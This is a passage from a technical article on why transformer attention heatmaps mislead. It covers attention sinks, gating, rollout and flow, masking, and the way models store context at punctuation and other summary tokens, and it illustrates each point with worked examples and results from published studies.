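The other weights sum to at most ε. If V is the length of the longest value vector, the right-hand side is no longer than δ + εV. Dividing by the sink's weight gives

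‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε).

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 1, the sink's value vector has length at most 0.16. An auditor can also use the result to show that a head is not idle. If a position receives 95% of the attention and its value vector has length 1, the head's output has length at least 0.9.

A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary size, which the head passes to many positions. If the vector is (2, 1) and three positions attend to it with weights of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.92, they receive about (1.80, 0.90), (1.90, 0.95) and (1.84, 0.92). These are all multiples of (2, 1), so the matrix of outputs has a rank close to 1. A head that passes different content to different positions produces outputs of higher rank.

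Fesser and colleagues first trained small models on tasks that required one computation or the other. When a head had to output zero for some tokens and copy the rest, it developed a sink with a value vector near zero. When a model had to add the content of one selected token to all the others, the sink's value vector was as long as those of ordinary tokens, and the outputs had a rank of about 1.

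Fesser and colleagues then examined DINOv2-G, a large model that processes images as a grid of small patches, each of which is a token. Sinks in its early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal, while sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and outputs with a rank of about 1. To check that these two groups work differently, they intervened on sinks in pretrained image models and measured the change in the patches' final vectors.

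| Intervention | Effect for idle sinks | Effect for broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | Small | Large |
| Replace it with the head's average sink value, or with a sink value from another image | Small | Fairly small |
| Replace it with the value vector of an ordinary token | Large | Large |
| Remove the attention to the sink | Large | Large |

A model can depend on an attention sink without using its content. If a head can't attend to the sink, all of its attention goes to the other tokens, as happened in Llama-2 when it could no longer attend to the start of the book.

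In the heads that Fesser and colleagues tested, replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with one from another image mostly did not cause serious errors (second row of the table). It should have if the sink passed on information about the image, so these sinks passed on much the same vector for every image. Even an ordinary-sized value vector therefore does not prove that a sink carries information about the input.

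This evidence comes from vision models, in which every patch can attend to every other, so any patch can collect information from the whole image and pass it on. In a language model with a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so a broadcast sink that carries information about the text would have to come later. The length of a value vector and the rank of a head's outputs are just as easy to compute in a language model, but Fesser and colleagues did not establish how common each type of sink is there.

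### Sinks in models that read images

Sinks are most directly misleading when people use attention to infer which part of an image a model relied on. Zhang and colleagues studied ten vision-language models, including the Gemma-4 models mentioned earlier. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention and lay outside the object the question was about. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four such tokens per image received 66% of the attention on the image.

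The sinks come largely from the language part of these models. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and sinks received 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other. The text token with the most attention is called the text sink, and in all seven models with strong image sinks, the image sinks' keys pointed in the same direction as its key. When the researchers gave the text sink's key to eight random image tokens in four of these models, those tokens received 91 to 97% of the image attention. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9%.

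Zhang and colleagues could therefore remove the sinks with a small edit. If u is the direction of the text sink's key, they changed the key k of each sink to

k − (k · u − m) u,

where m is the median of k · u over all image tokens. This takes away the unusual attraction of the token and leaves its value vector alone. They tested the edit on V*, a set of questions about small details in large photographs.

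| Model | Most-attended image token lies on the queried object | Accuracy | Same answer as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 47% | 0.73 → 0.73 | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 41% | 0.73 → 0.73 | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% → 72% | 0.71 → 0.68 | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 16% | 0.50 → 0.50 | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1% → 0% | 0.68 → 0.65 | 85% |

In the first four models, the heatmap changed drastically but the answers barely changed. The sinks had held 29 to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3 to 16% of the length of the attention output. In the original heatmaps of Qwen3-VL-8B, the darkest spot never fell on the queried object, although the model answered 73% of the questions correctly.

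The edit moved attention from the other sinks to the text sink and left attention on the object unchanged. The object became the darkest spot only because those sinks no longer drew more attention than it did. When Zhang and colleagues forced the freed attention onto the image instead, the object received up to 2.6 times as much as before, but accuracy did not change.

The cleaned heatmap was still useful for locating objects. Zhang and colleagues used it to choose which part of the image to enlarge when a model became uncertain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the enlarged part missed the object in 78% of cases when chosen with the original heatmap and in 10% when chosen with the cleaned one.

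Gemma-4 behaves differently because most of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the text sink often lies too far back to be inside it. Some image tokens receive the attention instead. Their keys point in a similar direction to the text sink's, but their value vectors have ordinary size, so the model does use their information. The edit shifted Gemma-4's output probabilities far more than those of the other models and did not clean up the heatmap. Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives very high attention but carries little information. By that definition, an auditor has to inspect the value vectors before deciding that a stripe in the heatmap is a sink.

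### Do sinks suppress weak signals?

Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks suppress unwanted content and do not only absorb spare attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vector of the first token points slightly away from those of other tokens (average cosine about −0.2), while the others point in slightly similar directions (about 0.2). Many small attention weights on ordinary tokens could therefore add up to a noticeable push in their common direction, and they argue that the sink cancels this push.

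A calculation shows how large this effect might be. Suppose a head gives the sink 0.8 of its attention, and the value vectors of the other tokens average to a vector of length 1. If the sink's value vector is zero, the output has a length of 0.2. If the sink's vector has a length of 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with the rest, it adds

0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.2) ≈ −0.03

in the direction of the content, which leaves 0.17. The attention weight does most of the suppressing, by reducing the content from 1 to 0.2, and the opposing vector removes another sixth. The sink also adds about 0.16 at right angles to the content, which makes the output as a whole slightly longer.

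Cunningham and Cirone tested their claim by shrinking the sink's value vector in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter, so the model depends on it. However, the test shrinks both the part of the vector that opposes the content and the part at right angles to it. The first token's vectors do not depend on the rest of the text, so later layers may have adapted to receiving a nearly constant vector. In that case, shrinking it would raise perplexity even if it cancelled nothing. Removing only the opposing part would show whether the model depends on the cancellation.

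They also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink's weight is somewhat below 1, whereas a purely passive sink should silence the head best at a weight of exactly 1. In their model, the squared length of the output at a sink weight α is approximately

α²‖v₁‖² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²,

where v₁ is the sink's value vector, κ is the average length of the other value vectors and γ is their average dot product with v₁. The minimum lies at

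α = (κ² − γ) / (‖v₁‖² + κ² − 2γ).

With the lengths from the example, this gives 0.93 for a cosine of −0.2 and 0.96 even for a cosine of 0, when the sink opposes nothing. A minimum below 1 is weak evidence of cancellation because any sink with a nonzero value vector can produce one.

The results of Gu and colleagues favour the passive account of why sinks form. Their models did equally well with sinks whose value was exactly zero and so could not oppose anything. Those models were small, though, and a model that has learned to use a non-zero value vector may well come to depend on it, as Llama-3.1-8B evidently has. The difference matters little to an auditor, because under both accounts a high weight on the first token reduces what the head passes on from the rest of the text and is not a sign that the model used the token's meaning.

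### Gates, registers and heatmaps without sinks

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to do nothing, providing another way should make sinks unnecessary. Gated attention, which Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplies the output of a head by a gate. In the simplest form, the head adds

gᵢ × Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ,

where the model computes gᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, from the vector at the attending position. A gate near zero silences the head whatever its attention weights are. Su and colleagues list gating among the main remedies for sinks and report that it also improves performance and makes models easier to compress.

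Fesser and colleagues trained several versions of an image model to test gating. One version had an extra pathway that collected information from the whole image and passed it to every patch without attention. They combined this pathway with a penalty on attention outputs that were the same for all patches.

| Version | Idle sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
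| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Pathway and penalty | – | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gates, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

Gates eliminated the idle sinks, as expected, but the number of broadcast sinks rose about fortyfold. The version with the fewest broadcast sinks had the worst accuracy. Gates may or may not have the same side effect in language models, because those models have a causal mask and a different task.

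Another remedy is to add registers, extra tokens that represent no part of the image. They keep sinks off the patches, which makes heatmaps easier to read. In DINOv2-G, registers took over most of the sink attention, and these sinks again fell into the two groups, most idle and some broadcast. The token that Xiao and colleagues placed at the start of every training text serves a similar purpose in a language model.

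A heatmap without sinks can be harder to interpret correctly, even though it may look like a more accurate record of what the model used. Suppose a head in an ordinary model gives 0.96 of its attention to the start marker, 0.03 to "deadline" and 0.01 to everything else. The marker's stripe in the heatmap is a sign that the head may be idle. If the auditor deletes the marker's column and rescales the rest, "deadline" gets 0.75, and an idle head looks as if it relies mainly on that word.

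In a gated model, the same mistake can occur without any rescaling. A head may give "deadline" a weight of 0.9 while its gate is 0.01, so the head adds almost nothing. The attention weights are the same whether the gate is open or closed, so a heatmap of them doesn't show the difference. Auditors therefore need to record the gates along with the weights and value vectors.

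## Why attention to a position is not attention to the word there

Gates and value vectors show how much a head takes from a position, but not which words that content came from. A heatmap labels each column with the word at that position in the text. This label is accurate in the first layer, where the residual stream at a position represents only its own token. In later layers, the stream also contains information that earlier heads have added from other positions. A heatmap of layer 20 therefore shows attention to mixtures of information from several words, each labelled with only the word at that position.

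### How much of a word stays at its position

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, which has 12 layers. They used gradients to estimate how strongly the vector at each position responds to each input token, and expressed the result as shares that sum to 100%.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
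| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The texts averaged 58 tokens, so if every token contributed equally to a position, each would account for about 1.7%. After the last layer, a word contributes several times that to its own position, but the other tokens together contribute far more. The nearest neighbours contribute the most in every layer, although the share from distant tokens grows in the deeper ones. A dark column in a BERT heatmap may therefore point to roughly the right part of a sentence even when it marks the wrong word.

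*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* reports much weaker mixing. In the average layer of the same model, other positions supplied 18.8% of a vector, while judging by the attention weights alone would give 97.1%. Part of the difference from Brunner's figures arises because Brunner and colleagues add up the sizes of the other tokens' contributions, whereas this method adds the vectors first, so opposing contributions cancel. Weak mixing accumulates across layers. If a position kept 81.2% of its vector in each of 12 layers, only 0.812¹² ≈ 8% of the original would remain.

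In newer models, the vectors at some positions lose information about their own token in the early layers. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means much alone. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the token at a position, or one of its neighbours, from the vector there. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. Accuracy did not drop this way at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suspect that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name. If so, a dark column labelled "astern" in a middle layer's attention map shows attention to a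 representation of "northeastern".

Brunner and colleagues, by contrast, could still identify 93% of tokens from BERT's last layer. Their test was easier because it involved picking the right token from the same text, while the Llama probes chose from a vocabulary of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. BERT's training also rewards it for reproducing most of its input. A linear probe can also fail when the information is still present in a more complicated form.

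A position can also hold information that appears nowhere in the text. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) converted the vector at the last token of a name into scores for every token in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top-scoring tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the middle and upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were related to the name. Most of this information came from the early feed-forward layers, which had learned it in training. A model can therefore complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" by attending to the name and retrieving the owner from that position, although the text never mentions Apple. An auditor who sees strong attention to a company's name in a cited document can't tell from the heatmap whether the answer came from the document or from the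 model's memory.

### A route that the last heatmap misses

Suppose a text contains the word "Friday", then a period, then the final token, from which the model predicts its answer. The model has two layers with one head each. In layer 1, the period gives 0.9 of its attention to "Friday" and 0.1 to itself, while the final token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the final token gives 0.8 to the period, 0.2 to itself and none to "Friday". ("None" here means a weight that rounds to zero.)

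The heatmap of layer 2 shows 0 for "Friday". But the period had already read the word when the final token read the period. If residual connections are ignored, this route carries

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

of the final token's attention back to "Friday". An auditor who looked only at the last layer would conclude that the model based its answer on a punctuation mark.

In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) gave five language models a text that states a secret code, followed by filler and a question about the code. The models kept the keys and values of only the latest 512 tokens. The code's keys and values were gone by the time a model processed the final token, so that token's attention to the code was exactly zero in every head. The models then chose among four possible codes, so chance accuracy was 25%. Muse Glimmer 30B chose correctly in 100% of trials, Mistral 7B in 97%,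 Llama 3.1 8B in 82%, Qwen2.5 3B in 47% and Qwen2.5 0.5B in 32%.

In this test the code was just beyond the final token's reach, and the token before the last could still attend to it. When the introduction to the code was longer and eight more positions separated the code from the final token, Muse Glimmer still scored 96% and Mistral 89%, but Llama fell to 56% and both Qwen models to near chance. DeLise and Cromelin point out that the two best models have layers designed to attend only to a window of recent tokens. Training with such windows may teach a model to pass information along, though five models are too few to establish this.

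Each layer can carry information back across a full window. With L layers and a window of W tokens, the final vector can depend on tokens up to

L(W − 1)

positions back, which is 16,352 for 32 layers and a window of 512. DeLise and Cromelin stress that this is only a limit on what is possible, and their Qwen results show how far a model can fall short of it.

Models also relay information through other positions even when they could read it directly. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) studied prompts that ask for a fact about a named subject. Some attention heads read from both the subject and the words that express the question. When the researchers stopped the earlier question words from attending to the subject, what these heads read from the question words favoured the correct answer less. The answer's average rank among all tokens fell from 1,278 to 1,446. Some of the attention to the question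 words had therefore delivered information about the subject.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer into one matrix of weights, A. To represent the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward, they average this matrix with the identity matrix I:

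Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½Iₗ.

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last. For each pair of positions, this multiplies the weights along every route between them and adds up the products. In the example, the weight from the final token to the period is now 0.4, and the weight from the period to "Friday" is 0.45, so "Friday" gets 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18.

Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between an input token and the final position. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, here min(0.4, 0.45) = 0.4.

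| Score for the final token | "Friday" | Period | Final token itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Both layers, without residual connections | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Attention rollout | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Attention flow | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The flow scores sum to more than 1 because the method calculates each one separately, and "Friday" and the period both use the pipe with a capacity of 0.4. Flow therefore tends to mark a group of tokens as important without ranking them clearly. It is also slow, because its computing time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length multiplies the time by 16.

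Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it should predict a singular verb because "key" is singular. They compared each method's scores with scores from gradients and from ablation, which replaces one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word. They also compared the methods' scores with gradients on a DistilBERT model trained to classify film reviews. The table gives the average rank correlations.

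| Method | Ablation, layer 1 | Ablation, layer 3 | Ablation, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 of DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Raw attention agreed well with ablation in the first layer, where each position still held its own word, but not at all in the third. Rollout and flow recovered the agreement in the deeper layers. But on DistilBERT, all three methods were nearly unrelated to the gradients, and rollout and flow barely improved on raw attention. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods with only one other way of scoring relevance, raw attention.

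### Why rollout fails in models that write text

The small transformer had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models with one, both methods would favour the first tokens of a text. In such a model, rollout can move weight to earlier positions but never to later ones, so more weight collects on the first token with each layer. If a position gives itself no attention, rollout halves the share of its own vector that the position keeps at every layer, leaving about one part in 69 billion after 36 layers.

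*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely attention rollout matches the influence of each position in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much the tokens at each position influence the prediction, averaged over many texts. Typically the first and the most recent tokens had the most influence and the middle had less. The researchers then calculated how far they would have to move rollout's weight, as a fraction of the text's length, to match the estimated influence. The average distance was 0.60 for standard rollout, which includes residual connections as a fixed half, and 0.62 without them, so including them this way hardly helped.

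The distance fell to 0.09 when they replaced the fixed half with a share λ measured in each layer,

λ = (‖x′‖ + ‖o‖ − ‖x‖) / (2‖x′‖),

where x is the residual stream before attention, o is the attention output and x′ = x + o. Suppose x has length 10, o has length 2, and the two are at right angles. Then x′ has length 10.2 and λ is 0.11, much less than one half. When the researchers set token vectors to zero instead of using gradients, the distances were similar, at 0.63 for standard rollout and 0.10 for the measured shares.

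The choice of λ matters as much in the two-layer example. The route to "Friday" has a weight of

0.8λ × 0.9λ = 0.72λ²,

which is 0.72 for λ = 1, 0.18 for λ = ½ and less than 0.01 for λ = 0.11. Attention weights don't determine λ, so they can't settle which of these numbers is right.

Herasimchyk and colleagues explain how influence depends on position across many texts, which is different from finding the word that led to a particular answer. For half of their models, they left the content of the texts out of the attention weights. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) found that standard rollout was less faithful on individual texts than a plain average of attention weights.

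### What rollout and flow leave out

Neither method includes the value vectors or the feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers might strengthen the trace of "Friday" at the period, erase it, or add related facts that the text doesn't contain.

Averaging the heads causes a further problem. Suppose one head in layer 1 copies "Friday" to the period, and a head in layer 2 attends to the period only to detect whether the sentence has ended. The second head's value matrix discards the part of the vector that represents "Friday", so the head passes on no information about the word. Rollout and flow still show a route from "Friday" through the period. Tracing each head separately would not solve this, because every head in layer 2 reads from a residual stream that contains the combined outputs of all the heads in layer 1.

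Information can also affect an answer through routes that these methods don't trace. If "Friday" changes the key at the period, it can change how much attention the final token gives to some other passage. Rollout misses this effect because it takes the attention weights as given. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) therefore describes rollout as revealing a model's internal routing but not measuring how much a token influences the prediction.

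### Blocked routes and open routes

Auditors can still rule out a word's influence on the output if a mask blocks every route from its position to the output. Suppose no other position can attend to position j in any layer. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so after layer 1 the vectors at all other positions are the same whatever word is at j. Layer 2 computes its vectors at those positions from these, so they are also the same, and this continues through every layer to the answer. In every ordinary language model, a causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. If a model writes its verdict before its reasons, the verdict therefore cannot depend on the wording of the reasons.

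To block an earlier word, an auditor has to mask it for all later positions in all layers. Masking only the final token's attention to "Friday" would change nothing in the two-layer example. The mask also has to be in place before the model processes later tokens. Deleting a confidential passage from the stored keys and values afterwards is not enough, because later positions may already contain information from it, as happened with the secret codes. When DeLise and Cromelin recomputed everything from the last 512 tokens, with the code just outside that window, average accuracy fell to 24.4%, which is chance.

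The guarantee covers a single position, so the same information may still reach the answer from a second mention elsewhere. The guarantee also holds only if attention is the only connection between positions. DeLise and Cromelin mention Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA model in which Mamba layers replace most of the attention layers. Mamba layers carry a running state from token to token, and masking the attention layers does not interrupt it.

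Small attention weights don't guarantee that little information from a word reaches a later position. Suppose 1,000 positions each give "Friday" a weight of 0.05 in layer 1, and the final token spreads its attention evenly over them in layer 2. Each of those layer 2 weights is only 0.001, but together the routes add up to 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.05, the same as a direct weight of 0.05. In a model with 32 layers, there are about 10³⁰ routes from a word to a position 100 tokens later, if staying in place for a layer counts as a step, so nobody can rule them out by looking at individual weights.

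The fact that information can reach a position also doesn't prove that the model used it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, if a standard language model's training starts from random parameters, two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same vector at the last position. They also found no such pair in billions of comparisons on six models. In principle, then, the last vector identifies every word of the prompt, including words that are irrelevant to the answer, so treating the presence of information as proof of its use would imply that every model uses every word for every answer.

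An auditor can test whether a model depends on attention between two positions by blocking it. Geva and colleagues did this with attention knockout, which sets the attention scores between chosen positions to minus infinity in a few neighbouring layers. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject of the prompt in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%.

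These drops show that the models depended on information taken directly from those positions in those layers, but not necessarily on the words there, because by then the last token of the subject also held facts from the feed-forward layers. If the probability had stayed the same, the subject could still have affected the answer through the words between it and the last position, because Geva and colleagues didn't block those words from attending to the subject.

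## How models store information on punctuation and other summary tokens

The tokens that models use to relay information are often commas or periods, like the period in the two-layer example. A summary token is a token where a model stores information about the preceding text. Heads in later layers can then read that information.

### Stories about people who love or hate parties

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, traced this behaviour in the language model Pythia-2.8b. Each of their test stories introduces two people, such as Carl, who "hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", and Jack, who loves parties and joins them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story stops at "Jack feels very". The model should continue with "excited", or with "nervous" if the last sentence is about Carl. Tigges and colleagues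 measured the model's preference by the logit difference, the score it gives the right word minus the score it gives the wrong one.

Tigges and colleagues first looked for the heads that most influenced the answer. At the final token, "very", these heads attended most to the second "Jack" or to "feels". At those two positions, heads attended most to the comma after "parties" in the sentence about Jack, and less to the words before it. The researchers used value-weighted attention, so the comma was not just an attention sink, a token that receives attention but contributes little to the output, as punctuation often does.

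To test whether the comma's content affected the answer, they used activation patching. They ran each story and a version with the two people's preferences reversed, then replaced value vectors from the first run with those from the second. They also froze every head's attention weights at their original values, because the heads could otherwise have stopped attending to the commas when the content there changed. With the weights frozen, any change in the answer comes from the content that the heads receive.

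| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The phrases (such as "Jack loves parties") and their commas | −75% |
| The phrases only, with the commas unchanged | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |

The commas mattered about as much as the words that state the preference. The two partial effects add up to the full one, which suggests that information about the preference travels by two largely separate routes. Tigges and colleagues also found that some heads responded mainly to changes in the words and others to changes in the commas. Two heads may therefore deliver the same information even though one's heatmap marks "loves" and the other's marks only the comma.

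The peak on the comma correctly shows that the model uses that position, because the heads take content from it and the answer changes when the content does. But the column's label is misleading about the source, since the comma is the same in both versions of the story and the preference comes from "loves" or "hates". An auditor could dismiss the column as a sink and delete it from the heatmap, which would hide half of the effect, or could conclude that the model bases its answers on punctuation. Replacing the comma's value vector, as Tigges and colleagues did, guards against the first mistake. To avoid the second, the auditor also has to change the earlier words one at a time and check which of them alter the vector at the comma.

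Tigges and colleagues then tested whether distance matters. They ended each preference with a period and added irrelevant text after it, for example about the person's hat. They divided the effect of patching the periods by the effect of patching the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of the periods relative to the phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
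| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 irrelevant tokens, the periods mattered 15% more than the phrases. The ratio doesn't show whether the periods gained influence or the phrases lost it. Tigges and colleagues call the result a first step, and 22 tokens is only about one sentence. If the trend continues over longer distances, attention weights will identify the decisive words in a long contract even less often than in these stories.

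### Commas in film reviews

The party stories all follow one template, so Tigges and colleagues repeated the test on one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They had found that language models represent sentiment mostly along a single direction in the residual stream, with positive text towards one end and negative text towards the other. Let d be a vector of length 1 in this direction and h the residual stream at some position. The operation

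h′ = h − (h · d) d

removes the sentiment and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If h is (3, 4) and d is (0, 1), for example, h′ is (3, 0).

The experiment used only reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b correctly classified as positive or negative. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and guessing would give 50%.

| What they removed | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Loss of logit difference |
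|---|---|---|
| The sentiment direction at every token | 38 | 71% |
| The sentiment direction at commas only | 18 | 18% |
| Everything that distinguishes one comma from another | 19 | 17% |
| Random directions at every token | under 1 | under 1% |

The commas account for nearly half of the sentiment direction's effect on accuracy, the figure Tigges and colleagues emphasise, but only a quarter of its effect on the logit difference. Accuracy changes only when the answer flips, so a modest drop in the logit difference can have a large effect on accuracy for reviews that the model had classified by a narrow margin.

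For the third row, Tigges and colleagues replaced each comma's vector with the average vector of all commas in the dataset. This lowered accuracy hardly more than removing the sentiment direction did, so sentiment was nearly all that the commas contributed to this task. They did not remove the sentiment direction from an equal number of ordinary words for comparison. The experiment shows that the model uses sentiment stored at commas, but not that commas matter more than the words beside them.

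Nouns can serve as summary tokens too. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", followed by "Conclusion: This movie is". Two heads copied sentiment from "incredible" and "enjoyed" to the second "movie", and later heads read it there. But patching this route shifted the logit difference by only 7% for one head and 4% for the other. Most of the important heads attended directly to the adjective and the verb, so an attention heatmap of this short prompt would mostly have marked the right words.

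### How much text a single position can hold

Other researchers have recovered much more than sentiment from single tokens. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tried to rebuild the whole preceding text from the vectors at one position. They combined the vectors that a model computes there in all its layers into a single vector eᵢ. They then trained a copy of the model to write out the earlier words w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ from eᵢ alone. The score

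Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

is low when the copy assigns the true text a high probability. In Wikipedia articles, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks had the lowest scores, while nouns had the highest. This held for all the models they examined, from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to reconstruct the text before a period from a language model's vector at that period. They used vectors from five layers of each of seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. The transformer reconstructed simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", every time. It usually reconstructed more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns exactly, and more than half of sentences with more varied grammar.

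They could also edit the stored sentence. Their analysis treats the vector at the period as a sum of parts, one for each word in its grammatical role or place in the order. To replace the subject "spy" with "baker", they computed

E′ = E − v(subject, spy) + v(subject, baker),

where E is the vector at the period and v is the estimated part for a word in a role. The small transformer then wrote out the edited sentence almost as reliably as it had reconstructed unedited ones.

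Neither experiment shows that the language model uses this information. A second network learned to extract it, and the original model may have no head that reads it. The simple sentences make this clear, because the small transformer could reconstruct them perfectly even from the first layer, before the model had done much processing. McCoy and colleagues built these sentences from 80 occupations and 16 verbs, which gives about 100,000 combinations. Seventeen yes-or-no answers are enough to tell that many sentences apart, and the vectors contain at least 1,600 numbers, so even faint traces of the words could be enough for a network trained to find them.

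There are plausible reasons why models would store information at these positions. McCoy and colleagues point out that, with a causal mask, the period is the first position that can attend to the whole sentence. *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* (Zhang, Lin and Li, 2025) offers an explanation based on training. Zhang and colleagues call very frequent tokens, such as "the", "of" and the comma, function tokens, and all others content tokens. A function token provides little information about what comes next, and the content token that often follows is hard to predict. They trained two models from scratch and found that predicting content tokens after function tokens dominated the training error. They argue that this pushes a model to activate, at function tokens, whatever is most useful from the context, and call this the function token hypothesis.

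The evidence comes from an analysis of about 5 million tokens of text in Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a vector down into a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Russia. In a middle layer, the period activated 51% of the features at least once, and the ten most frequent tokens together activated 76%. These figures are high partly because of the counting method. A period that occurs many thousands of times, after sentences on every subject, has many more chances to activate a given feature than a rare noun.

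Their interventions are more direct, but they have a similar weakness. Gemma normally answers "Japan" when asked where Mount Fuji is. When Zhang and colleagues activated the feature for Russia at the line break after the question, the model answered "Russia". When they activated a feature for speaking Chinese instead, it named Japan in Chinese. But this line break is the last token of the prompt, and the model computes the first word of its answer from the vector at that position. An edit there would probably change the answer whatever the token was, so the test doesn't show that function tokens are special.

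### Deleting punctuation from the text

If models rely on information stored at punctuation marks, deleting the marks should make their answers worse. Razzhigaev and colleagues tested this on the exam questions of MMLU and on BABILong, a benchmark that hides simple facts in long passages from books, here up to 4,000 tokens. They deleted punctuation, stop words (common words such as "the" and "and") or both. In a further condition, they used GPT-4o to delete only the stop words and punctuation marks it classified as unnecessary to the meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

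| Benchmark and model | Full text | No punctuation | No stop words | Neither | GPT-4o's selection deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
| BABILong, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
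| BABILong, Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| BABILong, Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

Without punctuation, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on MMLU and by 3 to 5 points on BABILong. Razzhigaev and colleagues take this as a sign that models store important context at punctuation tokens. The larger losses on long texts fit that view.

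The losses also have simpler explanations. Deleting these tokens, like other deletions, makes the text unlike the models' training data. Periods mark where one fact ends and the next begins, which matters when a short fact is in the middle of a novel. Stop words often carry meaning too, since "to" and "from" distinguish a person's destination from their starting point. Razzhigaev and colleagues did not compare these losses with those from deleting an equal number of other tokens.

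GPT-4o's selection of tokens to delete was meant to rule out a loss of meaning, but the results fit the storage account poorly. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did slightly worse on BABILong with that selection deleted than with all stop words and punctuation deleted, even though deleting fewer tokens should leave more places to store information.

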